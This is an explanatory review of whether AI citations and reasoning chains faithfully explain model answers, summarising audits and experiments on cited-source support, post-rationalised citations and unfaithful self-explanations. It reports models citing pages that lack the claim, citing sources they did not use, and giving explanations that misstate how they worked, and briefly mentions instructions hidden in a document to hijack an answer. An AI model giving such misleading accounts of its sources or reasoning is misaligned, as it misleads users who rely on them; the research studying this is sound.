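# Do AI citations and reasoning chains explain a model's actions to non-expert users?

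## What it means to explain a model's action, and how citations and reasoning chains are made

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They often attach citations, which are links or markers that tie a statement in the answer to a source. Many also display some version of the text that the model wrote before it answered. People widely take both as explanations of what the model did. Whether they are right depends on how the software produces the citations and the displayed text, and on what the reader wants to know.

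A model action is anything a model produces or does: an answer, a recommendation, a decision, or an operation carried out through a tool, such as sending an email. A non-expert user is someone who can read the explanation but cannot check the action from their own knowledge of the subject or of AI. This depends more on the situation than on the person, so a housing lawyer who can check an answer about deposits is still a non-expert when she asks about her blood pressure tablets.

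In a hypothetical case, a tenant who moved out on 1 March asks an assistant when her landlord must return the deposit. The assistant answers "by 31 March, because landlords have 30 days", and links to a housing agency's page. The tenant might want to know whether the answer is true, why the model gave it, or what would have changed it, such as a clause in the lease, a different page in the search results, or a differently worded question. These are separate questions. She can check the 30-day figure against the statute without learning how the model produced it, and a full technical record of the model's computation wouldn't tell her whether the figure is correct.

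### How an answer gets its citations

A model can answer from memory, meaning the patterns its training left in it. It can also write references from memory, with nothing connecting them to real documents. Most systems that cite sources therefore use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software first fetches passages and the model then answers with those passages in its input. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) notes in *Anthropic's new Citations API* that there is still a risk the model may answer from its training data. A statement's provenance is where it came from, either the retrieved text or the model's memory.

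*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers and finds that the most common design retrieves documents before generating the answer. It notes that developers still have to add a mechanism that links the answer to the documents, because retrieval does not produce citations by itself. These mechanisms differ a good deal.

In one design, the model writes the citation marker as part of the sentence, predicting it as it does every other word. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a local choice that depends on the text so far and any evidence in the input. Developers get models to write these markers through instructions in the prompt or further training, according to *C²-Cite* (2026).

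Other systems look for sources after the text is written. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes an early one that took text from any model, searched the web for evidence, and edited statements the evidence did not support. Google gave consumers a simpler version in Gemini. According to the March 2026 copy of Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, a button under each answer ran a search and highlighted in green the statements for which it found similar content. Google added that the link was "not necessarily what the Gemini app used to generate its response". The page's October successor, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, no longer lists the button and describes the links only as content related to parts of the response.

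Citations of this second kind, added after the answer is written, can still support its claims well. Saxena and colleagues ran both designs on the same small model and had two annotators from a university library check the results. The cited sources backed every claim in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards, and in 69% of answers where the model cited as it wrote. The annotators found citations that were invented or that pointed outside the reference collection in 37% of the first group and 41% of the second. The model had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial assistant, so the rates probably do not carry over to one. Even so, the result counts against treating a well-matched source as a sign of where an answer came from, because a search run after the writing can find a source that supports the text well but cannot have produced it. Finding a citation or a reason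 to fit an answer reached in another way is called post-rationalisation.

Timing alone does not establish provenance, though. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, offers developers both designs in one product, according to its documentation, *RAG Citations*. In "accurate" mode, the default, the model completes its answer and then maps citations onto it. In "fast" mode, citations appear inline and are slightly less precise. The model's input includes the developer's documents in both modes, so a citation added at the end may well point to a passage that the answer drew on, but nobody can tell from the citation whether it does. Other methods investigate provenance directly by tracing a finished sentence back to passages through the model's hidden states or attention patterns (numbers inside the network that record what it computed and which earlier words it weighted). *C²-Cite*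 classes these methods as closer to interpretation than to ordinary citing, and they require extra computation.

A stricter arrangement leaves the quoting to software. Anthropic's *Citations* documents a feature that developers can switch on when they send documents to Claude through the company's API, the interface by which one program calls another. The software splits each document into sentences. Claude writes its answer with pointers in a fixed format, and the software turns each pointer into the quoted sentence and its location, which is a range of characters in plain text or a page number in a PDF. Because the software copies the quotation from the document, Claude cannot make one up. Claude still chooses where to point, though, so a genuine quotation can be irrelevant. Anthropic also warns developers who extract data this way that the API does not guarantee a citation for each field.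 Developers can add a title and background notes to a document, and these go into the model's input, but Claude cannot cite them, so an answer may depend on text that never appears in a citation.

According to the documentation, citations point to passages that *support* each claim. Anthropic (2025) went further when it announced the same feature, promising references to the sentences that Claude "uses to generate responses". Nothing in the steps above shows that Claude used the sentences it cites. In the documentation's own example, the supplied document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." Asked what colour the grass and sky are, Claude cites both sentences in its answer, but it would presumably have given the same colours without the document.

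Web search citations are often less specific. In the format that Google documents for developers who connect Gemini to its search engine, each citation links part of the answer to a web address. It doesn't show where on the page the relevant passage is, so the tenant would have to find the mention of 30 days herself.

### How a reasoning chain is made

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A reasoning chain, also called a chain of thought, is text that the model writes in the same way before its answer. The programmer Armin Ronacher writes that these chains "really are just text", which a parser routes into a separate stream when it finds a special marker. Products often show users only a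 summary of that stream.

The reasoning chain matters because it becomes part of the input the model uses to produce its answer. Suppose that before answering the tenant, the model writes that the tenancy ended on 1 March, that the landlord has 30 days, and that 30 days from 1 March is 31 March. If the chain had contained "14 days" instead, the answer would probably have been 15 March.

There is a theoretical reason why this helps. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it performs a fixed depth of computation per token. No fixed depth is enough for problems that need more dependent steps as they get larger. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models reason, explains that writing out steps removes this limit, because each new token brings another pass through all the layers and the text serves as external memory. The survey also describes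 research that found components inside models, called "iteration heads", that carry information from one step to the next. In a counting task, such a component attends to "Step 4" while the model produces "Step 5".

So the chain helps the model reach its answer, but its words do not necessarily describe how. Pan and colleagues also report experiments in which models could still solve complex problems after researchers replaced the meaningful steps with rows of dots, apparently because the models needed the extra passes rather than the words. Other studies in the survey found that models followed the written procedure and guessed directly from the question at the same time, with the two routes merging in later layers. The written chain can record at most one of those routes, so it may leave out something that changed the answer.

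A post-hoc explanation can look much like a reasoning chain on the screen, but the model writes it after the answer, on request or by default. Write *q* for the question, *c* for the chain, *a* for the answer and *e* for the later explanation. The model draws *c* from the probabilities P(*c* | *q*), then *a* from P(*a* | *q*, *c*). If the tenant now asks "why 31 March?", it draws *e* from something like P(*e* | *q*, *a*). The explanation comes too late to have influenced the answer. The model may also no longer have the chain. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, illustrates a conversation in which the software keeps the questions and answers from turn to turn but discards the reasoning. In such a conversation the model explains an answer without access to the steps that preceded it, much like an outsider reading the transcript.

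### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew the distinction that most later work relies on. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's output. It can be either one without the other. In their example, a component that learns to write explanations from human-written ones will produce text that reads well, but nothing ensures that the text reflects how the model works. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with convincing reasons that played no part in it, may act on those reasons.

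Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness. People who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and people who do not can only report whether it sounds right. The evidence has to come from the model. One approach they discuss erases the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and checks whether the output changes. More generally, a counterfactual test changes one thing, reruns the model, and compares the actions. This also answers the tenant's third question, about what would have made a difference. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, so they ask for faithfulness to be judged by degree rather than as yes or no.

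Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, applies the worry to models that describe their own behaviour. He argues that a model generates an explanation the same way it generated the answer, by predicting plausible next tokens, without access to the activations or training data that led to the answer. The explanation therefore deserves no more authority than the answer. Asking for both in one prompt may improve the answer, but in his view it does not ground the explanation. He calls such statements "exoplanations" because they stand outside the thing they purport to explain. Google similarly tells users in *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, including how it cites sources.

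The argument shows that a model's account of itself is not guaranteed to be accurate. It gives weaker support for the claim that such accounts are always wrong, because the second run uses the same network on much the same text and may identify considerations that did matter in the first. Sarkar himself mentions one study in which models' own accounts did about as well as a standard technical method at identifying influential input. The argument also applies less well to reasoning chains than to post-hoc explanations, because the chain is part of the input from which the model generates its answer. Sarkar exempts citations to web sources, which he counts as true explanations because they rely on mechanisms separate from the model. That seems right for a passage that software copies from a document, at least as evidence of what the document contains. But the exemption should not cover a citation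 marker that the model itself predicted, or a link that a search found afterwards.

### Three tests, applied to the tenant

Sarkar says users mostly need help deciding whether an answer is correct and whether they can trust it. An explanation can provide that help without being faithful. In a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg, a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, although the highlights don't reflect how the system reached its answers.

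An explanation can therefore be tested for support, faithfulness and usefulness. It is supported if a reader who opens the source finds the same claim there or, for reasons without a source, if the facts and the logic bear out the conclusion. It is faithful if it describes what actually produced the action. It is useful if a non-expert can use it to tell a good action from a bad one, and so avoid overreliance, which means accepting a model's action when it is wrong. The tenant can check support herself if she has the patience. Checking faithfulness requires someone who can rerun the model, and checking usefulness requires trials with readers, because one user's satisfaction is weak evidence.

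Suppose the law where the tenant lives gives landlords 30 days, and the agency's page gives the same figure. Her answer passes the test of support. An engineer then changes the figure to 45 days in the copy of the page in the model's input and reruns the question several times, because a model's answers can vary from run to run. The answer stays at 31 March. The figure evidently came from the model's memory, so the citation fails the test of faithfulness as an account of where the answer came from. The tenant is not harmed, because she still has the right date and a page she can show the landlord.

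In another version of the case, the legislature cut the period to 14 days last year, and the agency has not updated its page. This time the model does take its figure from the page, since its answer moves to 15 April when the engineer changes the page's 30 days to 45. The citation passes the tests for both support and faithfulness. But the tenant reads the page, finds the 30 days, and waits until 31 March for money that the landlord owed her by 15 March.

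## AI search and research reports: whether the cited page says what the answer says

The tenant could at least find the 30 days on the page the assistant cited. People who use AI search often can't find the claim on the cited page, even though the link works and the page covers the right subject. Two audits from 2026 measured how common this is, one for ordinary search answers and the other for long research reports.

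### One citation, step by step

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 under what definition of "significant" it is true that 99% of people infected with Covid-19 have no significant illness from it. GPT-5 answered that if only death counts as significant, about 99.4% did not die. It cited an archived page of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

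The link opens a page with the CDC's estimates of COVID-19 infections, hospital admissions and deaths from February 2020 to September 2021. The topic matches, but the figure of 99.4% does not appear on the page. GPT-5 may well have calculated it from the page's totals of about 921,000 deaths and 146.6 million infections, which give a death rate of 0.63% and a survival rate of 99.4%. To confirm this, a reader has to guess which numbers to divide and know to use estimated infections, rather than confirmed cases, as the denominator. The page also gives 7.5 million hospital admissions, about 5% of infections, so the 99% claim is wrong if a hospital stay counts as significant.

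Seo and colleagues gave this citation their lowest mark, "fabricated". The mark is fair for the citation, since the page does not state the figure and the cited sentence does not show the sum, though it is a harsh description of the number itself.

Each of these checks is harder than the one before. Anyone can see whether a link opens, and a headline usually shows whether the page is on topic. To establish that a claim is missing, a reader has to read the whole page, because the claim could be in a footnote or in different words. A non-expert may not recognise a restatement, or may accept a sentence that resembles the claim but concerns a different group or period. So a non-expert who opens a citation at all will probably stop once the topic matches, because nothing looks wrong at that point.

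In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting and consulting firm PwC ran the three checks separately on research reports from 14 models. For the eleven leading commercial models, 94 to 100% of the links opened, 81 to 96% led to a page on the topic, and only 39 to 77% led to a page that supported the claim. The gap between the last two figures was widest for GPT-5 Mini, with 87% of its citations on topic and 39% supporting the claim. A reader who checked only the topic would have accepted nearly half of that model's citations even though the cited pages didn't support the claims.

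Models also find the right document more easily than the right passage. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two small open models could name a source document for each claim and copy out the supporting words. It scored both tasks with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises wrong choices as well as missed ones. On biomedical questions, one of the models scored 58 for documents and 6 for passages when it worked from instructions alone. The passage score is strict, because the model had to match a passage marked in advance and another might have served as well. Still, the researchers met the same problem in two existing question sets, from which they discarded about 850 examples because the accompanying documents gave background on the topic without stating the answer outright.

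### What the CiteTrace audit counted

To build their CiteTrace dataset, Seo and colleagues took 400 question titles from each of 28 sites on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer network covering subjects from medicine to bicycle repair. Between 26 March and 9 April 2026, they put all 11,200 to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity, with web search switched on. The answers contained about 1.27 million citations. The researchers downloaded the cited pages where they could, removed fragments that nobody could grade, and had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge the remaining 761,495.

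Each citation received three scores from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure. *Intent–purpose alignment* measured whether the page's purpose suited the user's need. The judge labeled the question (such as a request for a fact or for instructions) and the page (such as promotion, information or discussion), and a fixed grid converted the pair of labels into a score. A sales page cited for a factual question scored 1. Only 5.1% of citations failed on this measure.

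*Source suitability* uses a similar grid to score each type of publisher by the subject of the page. On medical subjects, a government agency or a research paper scores 5, a company 2, and a blog or forum 1. On programming, a forum scores 5 because programmers rely on them. Overall, 27.1% of citations failed. The failure rate was 38.3% in medicine, law and finance and 21.1% elsewhere.

Panels of specialists rated every cell of this grid and largely agreed with it, so it is a reasonable summary of the kinds of publisher that experts trust. It does not measure whether a given page is right. Wikipedia's article on a disease would score 1 because Wikipedia is in the same category as anonymous forums, while the tenant's housing agency would score 5 even though its page is out of date.

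*Answer–source fidelity* is the only score that tests support. The judge compares the cited sentence with the text of the page and picks one of five labels:

| Label | Meaning | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The page contains the claim | 61.2% |
| Amplified | The answer is more certain or more general than the page | 7.1% |
| Contradicted | The page argues the opposite | 1.1% |
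| Misattributed | The page has related material, but in another context | 6.1% |
| Fabricated | The claim is not on the page | 24.5% |

Seo and colleagues write in their abstract that 30.6% of citations distort their sources. That figure combines fabricated and misattributed citations, and "distort" is a loose word for them because in most cases the page simply lacks the claim. The figure also excludes citations whose page contradicts the claim, because they score 3 and therefore pass, although a contradictory page may well leave a user worse off than one that doesn't address the claim. If a citation passes only when its page makes the same claim as the answer, the failure rate is 38.8%.

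An answer can be correct even when its citation fails. In another of the team's examples, a Grok model from xAI correctly described the layers of an image-recognition system but cited a tutorial that doesn't mention them. The details came from the original 2016 paper. When the researchers asked how much vitamin A there is in a gram of fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but the share of citations that failed on fidelity ranged from none for the two Claude models to all for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. A user could not have told from the conclusions which answers had support.

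The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on about 90% of a 200-citation sample. That agreement is high enough for using these rates to compare models, but less adequate for judging any one citation. Seo and colleagues treat the comparisons as their main result.

The missing pages are a bigger problem. The researchers could not retrieve the pages behind more than a third of all citations, because forums and blogs often blocked the download and the software could not read PDFs. Seo and colleagues call their failure rates lower bounds, but this is only partly true for suitability. The missing forums and blogs would have raised that rate, while many of the missing PDFs were official reports and research papers, which would have lowered it. For fidelity, nobody knows whether the unread pages supported the answers' claims more or less often than the pages that were read.

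The choice of questions probably raises the failure rates. The researchers chose subjects that require expertise and in which companies have an interest in the answer, and excluded subjects with a single correct answer, such as mathematics. Everyday questions may well produce fewer failures.

The paper's abstract gives the share of users who encounter at least one bad citation as up to 96%, but the body gives it as up to 90%. The detailed results support the higher figure, though they count answers rather than users. Grok 4.1 Fast in its reasoning mode was the worst of the ten models, with a bad citation in 96.1% of its answers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the best, with 71.3%. An answer counts if a single citation fails any of the three scores, so citing an accurate blog post about medicine is enough. On fidelity alone, the share of answers with a failure ranged from 35.6% for Claude Haiku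 to 91.8% for the same Grok model.

### GPT-5 against Claude Haiku

GPT-5 chose the most suitable sources of the ten models. Only 8.0% of its citations failed on suitability, but 42.3% failed on fidelity. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest fidelity failure rate, 12.3%, but 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable. GPT-5 took 42% of its citations from official institutions and 5% from blogs, compared with 13% and 32% for Claude Haiku. For example, when asked why people should avoid exercise after giving blood, Claude Haiku cited a fitness app's blog, which did contain the answer's warning about dizziness and bruising.

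The evidence is thin for the trade-off Seo and colleagues see between fidelity and suitability. They call it a trade-off because no model did well on both, but models from the same company scored similarly, so there are closer to five independent cases than ten. Google's two models had failure rates of around 30% or more on both. Perplexity's reasoning model failed on fidelity 18.0% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the company's standard model. Its suitability failure rate was only 1.5 points higher, so fidelity can evidently improve without much loss of suitability.

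The judge may also have graded the wrong text. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the researchers took the two sentences before each citation marker, and one of the two may have had nothing to do with the source. For Anthropic, they took a field called "cited_text", which they describe as part of the answer, but in Anthropic's API that field holds words copied from the source. If the judge graded those words, it was comparing the source with itself, and Claude would almost always pass. The blood-donation sentence matches the blog almost word for word, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

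The PwC audit offers a partial check, because Onweller and colleagues took their sentences from the models' own reports. Five models appear in both audits:

| Model | Citations failing on fidelity, Seo and colleagues | Claims without support, Onweller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 31.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 51.5% |
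| GPT-5 Mini | 44.9% | 61.1% |

The order is nearly the same, so Claude Haiku's lead over GPT-5 Mini is probably real, but Haiku's 12.3% seems too low to be a general failure rate. The lead also doesn't extend to every Claude model. In the PwC audit, GPT-5.2 had support for 59% of its claims and Claude Opus 4.6 for 54%.

### Research reports and the number of searches

The rates in the PwC audit are higher partly because the task is harder. Onweller and colleagues tested deep research agents, models that search the web many times and then write a long report. The questions came from two collections built to challenge such agents. A program split each report into sentences and paired them with links, and an AI judge compared each sentence with the linked page. A claim failed if the page contradicted it or did not include it, or if the judge's verdict was uncertain.

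The researchers then varied the maximum number of tool calls, which are requests such as a web search, for two models. The share of claims with support fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

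Onweller and colleagues summarise this as an average drop of about 42%. That figure is in percentage points and is the mean of a 62-point fall for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point fall for Claude Opus 4.6. In relative terms, GPT-5.4 lost almost four-fifths of its initial rate and Claude Opus 4.6 a little over a quarter. Throughout, at least 92% of links opened and at least 92% of pages were on topic, so a reader who checked only those two things would have noticed no decline.

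Onweller and colleagues prefer information overload as the explanation, meaning that with more pages to combine, a model mixes up which page its information came from. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Longer searches may also produce reports with more specific claims, which are harder to support. And when a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every uncited sentence before it, which could add failures in longer passages. CiteTrace also gives some reason for caution, because answers with more than 20 citations had a lower fidelity failure rate (28.2%) than answers with one to five (33.7%), although the number of citations is not the same as the number of searches.

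The exact percentages are uncertain for several reasons. Onweller and colleagues checked 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand but don't report how often they agreed with it. For the topic check, they cut each page to its first 5,000 characters, which is fewer than a thousand English words. They don't say whether they did the same for the support check, but if they did, any figure further down a page would have counted as absent. Seo and colleagues allowed 50,000 characters. The PwC team also reports using 130 questions, but success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% are impossible with 130 questions and possible with 30, so each model may have answered far fewer than 130.

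### Earlier studies and newer models

In 2025, the concern was often whether the links worked at all. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The tools often made up links, cited copies of articles on other sites, and gave wrong answers when they should have declined to answer. Paid versions gave confident but wrong answers more often than free ones.

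Working links were far more common in the PwC audit, though the tasks differ too much to measure a trend. In CiteTrace, 14 to 16% of the links cited by Google's two models were unreachable, compared with 2 to 5% for the other models. One GPT-5 citation pointed to a US government climate report on a site that had closed the previous year.

Support for claims shows less sign of improvement. Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup, an automated check of whether sources support medical answers. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: 50 to 90% of answers from seven models lacked full support, and about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported. Newer versions do not always cite better. In the PwC audit, 77% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims were supported, compared with 54%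 for its successor, Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 also did worse than GPT-5.2, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than Sonnet 4.5.

Al Kalbani and colleagues tested more recent models under easier conditions. They supplied 102 scientific articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe, and asked three tools for a quotation and page number from each. A script searched the articles for the quotations. All 100 quotations from Codex, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, appeared word for word on the page it named. All 101 from Claude Code, which ran on Claude Opus 5, were genuine, but three had the wrong page number. Google's NotebookLM altered the wording in 7 of 101, and more than half of its exact quotations were not on the page it gave.

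These results show that current models can copy accurately from documents they are given when the instructions require it, but they don't measure how often the same models support their claims in an open web search. The tools also misread what they had quoted. When asked whether each article discussed the plume in substance or only mentioned it, they classed 40 to 79% of the passing mentions as substantial.

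Two specialists then read longer summaries that the tools had written from the same articles. One summary described the plume as a warm, moist layer. Several of the articles also describe it that way, so checking the summary against them would not have exposed the error. The specialists caught it because it conflicts with the plume's original description, in a 1968 paper, as warm, dry air above a moist layer.

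## Citations to passages the model did not use

In one version of the tenant's case, the agency's page supported the answer, but the model had taken the figure from memory. The audits of AI search would have passed such a citation because they compared answers with pages. A careful reader would also have accepted it.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) calls a citation correct if the document supports the claim. A correct citation is also faithful if the model retrieved the document and the document had a causal effect on the claim. If a model recalls that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then finds a document that says so, the citation is correct but post-rationalised. Post-rationalising can also produce a wrong citation, because a model that only matches words might cite a document that mentions Berlin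 only for its nightlife.

### Planting words in a passage

Wallat and colleagues tested whether matching words attract citations from Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite retrieved documents. They collected cited answers to real users' questions, copied the few words attached to a citation into a different document, and asked the same questions again. In one case, the model had answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in the Rocky films. The researchers added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model then cited that passage too.

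Command R+ cited 12% of the altered documents when they came from unrelated questions, and 57% when it had judged them relevant the first time but had not cited them. The abstract's claim that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness overstates this result. The experiment measured how often the model cited a document containing a planted phrase, and an extra citation to Nixon's speech doesn't show that the model's original citations were unfaithful.

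Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, with a comparison run in which they planted nothing. They used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and allowed one citation per sentence, so the model had to drop its original source to cite the altered one. It made this switch for 9 to 15% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. Three search agents that other teams had built from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better.

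In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model cited an article on Heath Ledger for the statement that he played the Joker. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a Batman cartoon's plot summary, the model cited the summary instead. The altered summary is about the Joker, so those words arguably hint at the answer, which makes this case less clear than the one with Nixon's speech. But the Ledger article was still available and stated the fact outright.

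Planting words shows what leads a model to cite a document, but not whether the model's answer came from a document. Wallat and colleagues considered altering the relevant information in the cited document instead, but left that to future work because they thought it would require a better view of the model's internal process.

### Replacing a date in every passage

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran a large-scale test much like the engineer's with the tenant's 30 days, and looked only at what the model wrote next. Suppose a user asks when a well-known bridge opened. The software retrieves five passages, three of which give 1931, and the model answers "1931" and cites passage 2. The tester then changes 1931 to 1956 throughout the passages, including their titles, and asks the question again.

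If the model answers 1956, the tester counts the answer as coming from the passages, and if it answers 1931, as coming from memory. The tester can't classify an answer that contains both years or neither. The tester also has to skip questions that contain the date, such as "Which bridge opened in 1931?", because the model could copy it from the question.

Abbas and colleagues ran this test on six open models, with 800 factual questions for each. The rates in this table cover claims with a date or other number that appeared in both the answer and the passages:

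| Model | Parameters | Claims from memory | Share of those claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 1.2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 6.5% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 8.3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 8.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.8 billion | 13.3% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 15.7% | 94% |

The four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters cited 89 to 100% of the claims they answered from memory and 93 to 98% of those they took from the passages. A reader can therefore tell almost nothing from the presence of a citation about whether the claim came from memory or from the passages.

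In one case, the user asked who played a character called Snowman, and the altered passages dated the film, *Smokey and the Bandit*, to 1952. Qwen2.5-7B answered Jerry Reed, gave the correct year, 1977, and cited three of the passages. The actor's name may well have come from those passages. The test labels only the date, so it doesn't show whether the model used the passages for the rest of the sentence.

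### How much the rates depend on the edit

By default, Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 18 to 40 years. Moves of only two to five years lowered the rate from 8.2% to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 13.3% to 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B, while moves of 120 to 200 years raised the rates to 16.3% and 17.6% respectively. A model is evidently more likely to answer from memory when the altered date is absurd, which is sensible. Abbas and colleagues concede that they are measuring "resistance to contradicting evidence" rather than provenance in general. The smallest edits give the best estimates, because a plausible wrong date gives the model less reason to reject the page.

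Small details of the procedure also affect the results. In an earlier version, the researchers changed dates in the text of passages but not in their titles, so a model could still read the right year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The same model answered 5.4% of claims from memory with no worked examples in the prompt and 12.6% with four.

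In about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5-14B gave both the altered date and the date from its training, and wrote that the source seemed wrong. The test had not allowed for this kind of answer. For example, when the passages put the last season of the television series *Jersey Shore* in 2029, the model repeated the year but added that the dates seemed "unusually high" and might be an error. It also did this in 7.9% of records with the smallest edits, so impossible years don't explain all of these answers. The other five models gave six such answers in total.

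Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the rate for Qwen2.5-14B from 13.3% to 20.0%. Neither label fits well, because the answers draw on both origins. They make that fairly clear, so a user at least learns that there is a conflict to look into.

These are also small models, released in 2024. The rate rose with size among the Qwen models, perhaps because larger models remember more, but Llama-3.1-8B had a higher rate than a Qwen model almost twice its size. The trend may not hold for the much larger models behind commercial assistants, which might answer from memory more often or flag more conflicts. The substitution doesn't require access to a model's internals, so a developer who controls the retrieved passages could run it on a commercial model.

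The results are even narrower in subject matter. Around 70% of the answers to the main set of questions contained a number that the researchers could replace, and most of those numbers were dates. In two other sets, one of long explanations and one of lists, only 16.5% and 21.8% of answers contained such a number, and the test found seven claims from memory in all. The results give no estimate for explanatory answers, such as why a landlord may keep part of a deposit.

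### Why checking support does not reveal the origin

In the bridge example, passage 2 gave 1931 before anyone edited it, so a perfect support checker would approve the original citation even if the model had never used the passage. Abbas and colleagues argue that checking support therefore cannot expose post-rationalised citations, and their argument is sound.

In their experiment, the researchers tested whether automatic checkers would give lower scores to claims from memory, which would make those claims easier to find. The checkers were small language models trained to judge whether one text implies another, and they scored each claim against the passages. The researchers then measured the chance that a checker ranked a random claim from memory as more suspect than a random claim from the passages, so guessing would score 0.5. The main checker did about as well as guessing, scoring between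 0.45 and 0.55 on the six models, and three others did no better overall.

But the checkers were reading the altered passages, which contradicted every claim the model had made from memory. For *Smokey and the Bandit*, the claimed year was 1977 and the passages gave 1952, which a competent checker should have noticed. For Qwen2.5-7B, searching the cited passage for the claimed year would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, since the year appeared there for 96.5% of the cited claims taken from the passages and for none of the 35 made from memory. So the measured failure is at least partly due to weak checkers, and a larger model acting as judge might well have done better. A better checker would not help with ordinary citations, though, because the unaltered page contains the date whether or not the model used it.

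### Removing passages instead of changing them

Another way to find out what a model relied on is to take parts of the input away. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete random sets of sentences from the passages and measure how likely the model is to write the same statement each time. Let *f* be that probability, and let *v*₁ be 1 if the first sentence stays and 0 if it goes, with *v*₂, *v*₃ and so on for the others. The method then fits a simple equation:

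log(*f* / (1 − *f*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Each weight *w* is a sentence's score, and a high score means that the statement becomes much less likely without that sentence. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This reduces the number of runs needed, and 32 were enough in one example with 98 sentences.

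ContextCite can find a sentence that the model misread, which a search for supporting text would miss. When researchers hid instructions in a document to hijack the model's answer, ContextCite also ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

The deletion method works less well for the bridge's opening year. Three passages give the year as 1931, and each run deletes any given sentence with a probability of one half, so all three mentions disappear in only one run in eight. In the rest, the model can still read the year in at least one passage, so no single sentence seems to matter much. If the model learned the date in training, it can write 1931 even when all three mentions are gone. A low score may therefore mean that the date came from training, or that several passages gave it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge both difficulties.

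When Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B's claims, it scored 0.507, no better than guessing. They argue that deleting a passage removes support for 1931 without giving the model another date, whereas substituting a different date forces it to choose. That seems right, but their comparison treats the substitution test's labels as correct, and ContextCite was built to measure something different, namely how much a passage contributes to a statement.

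### Inside one model's decision to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the network itself. They ran simple questions through Llama-3.1-8B twice, with prompts that differed only in the document. For the capital of Uganda, one document read "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the other was a sentence of similar form with no bearing on the question. The instructions told the model to cite the document only if it contained relevant information.

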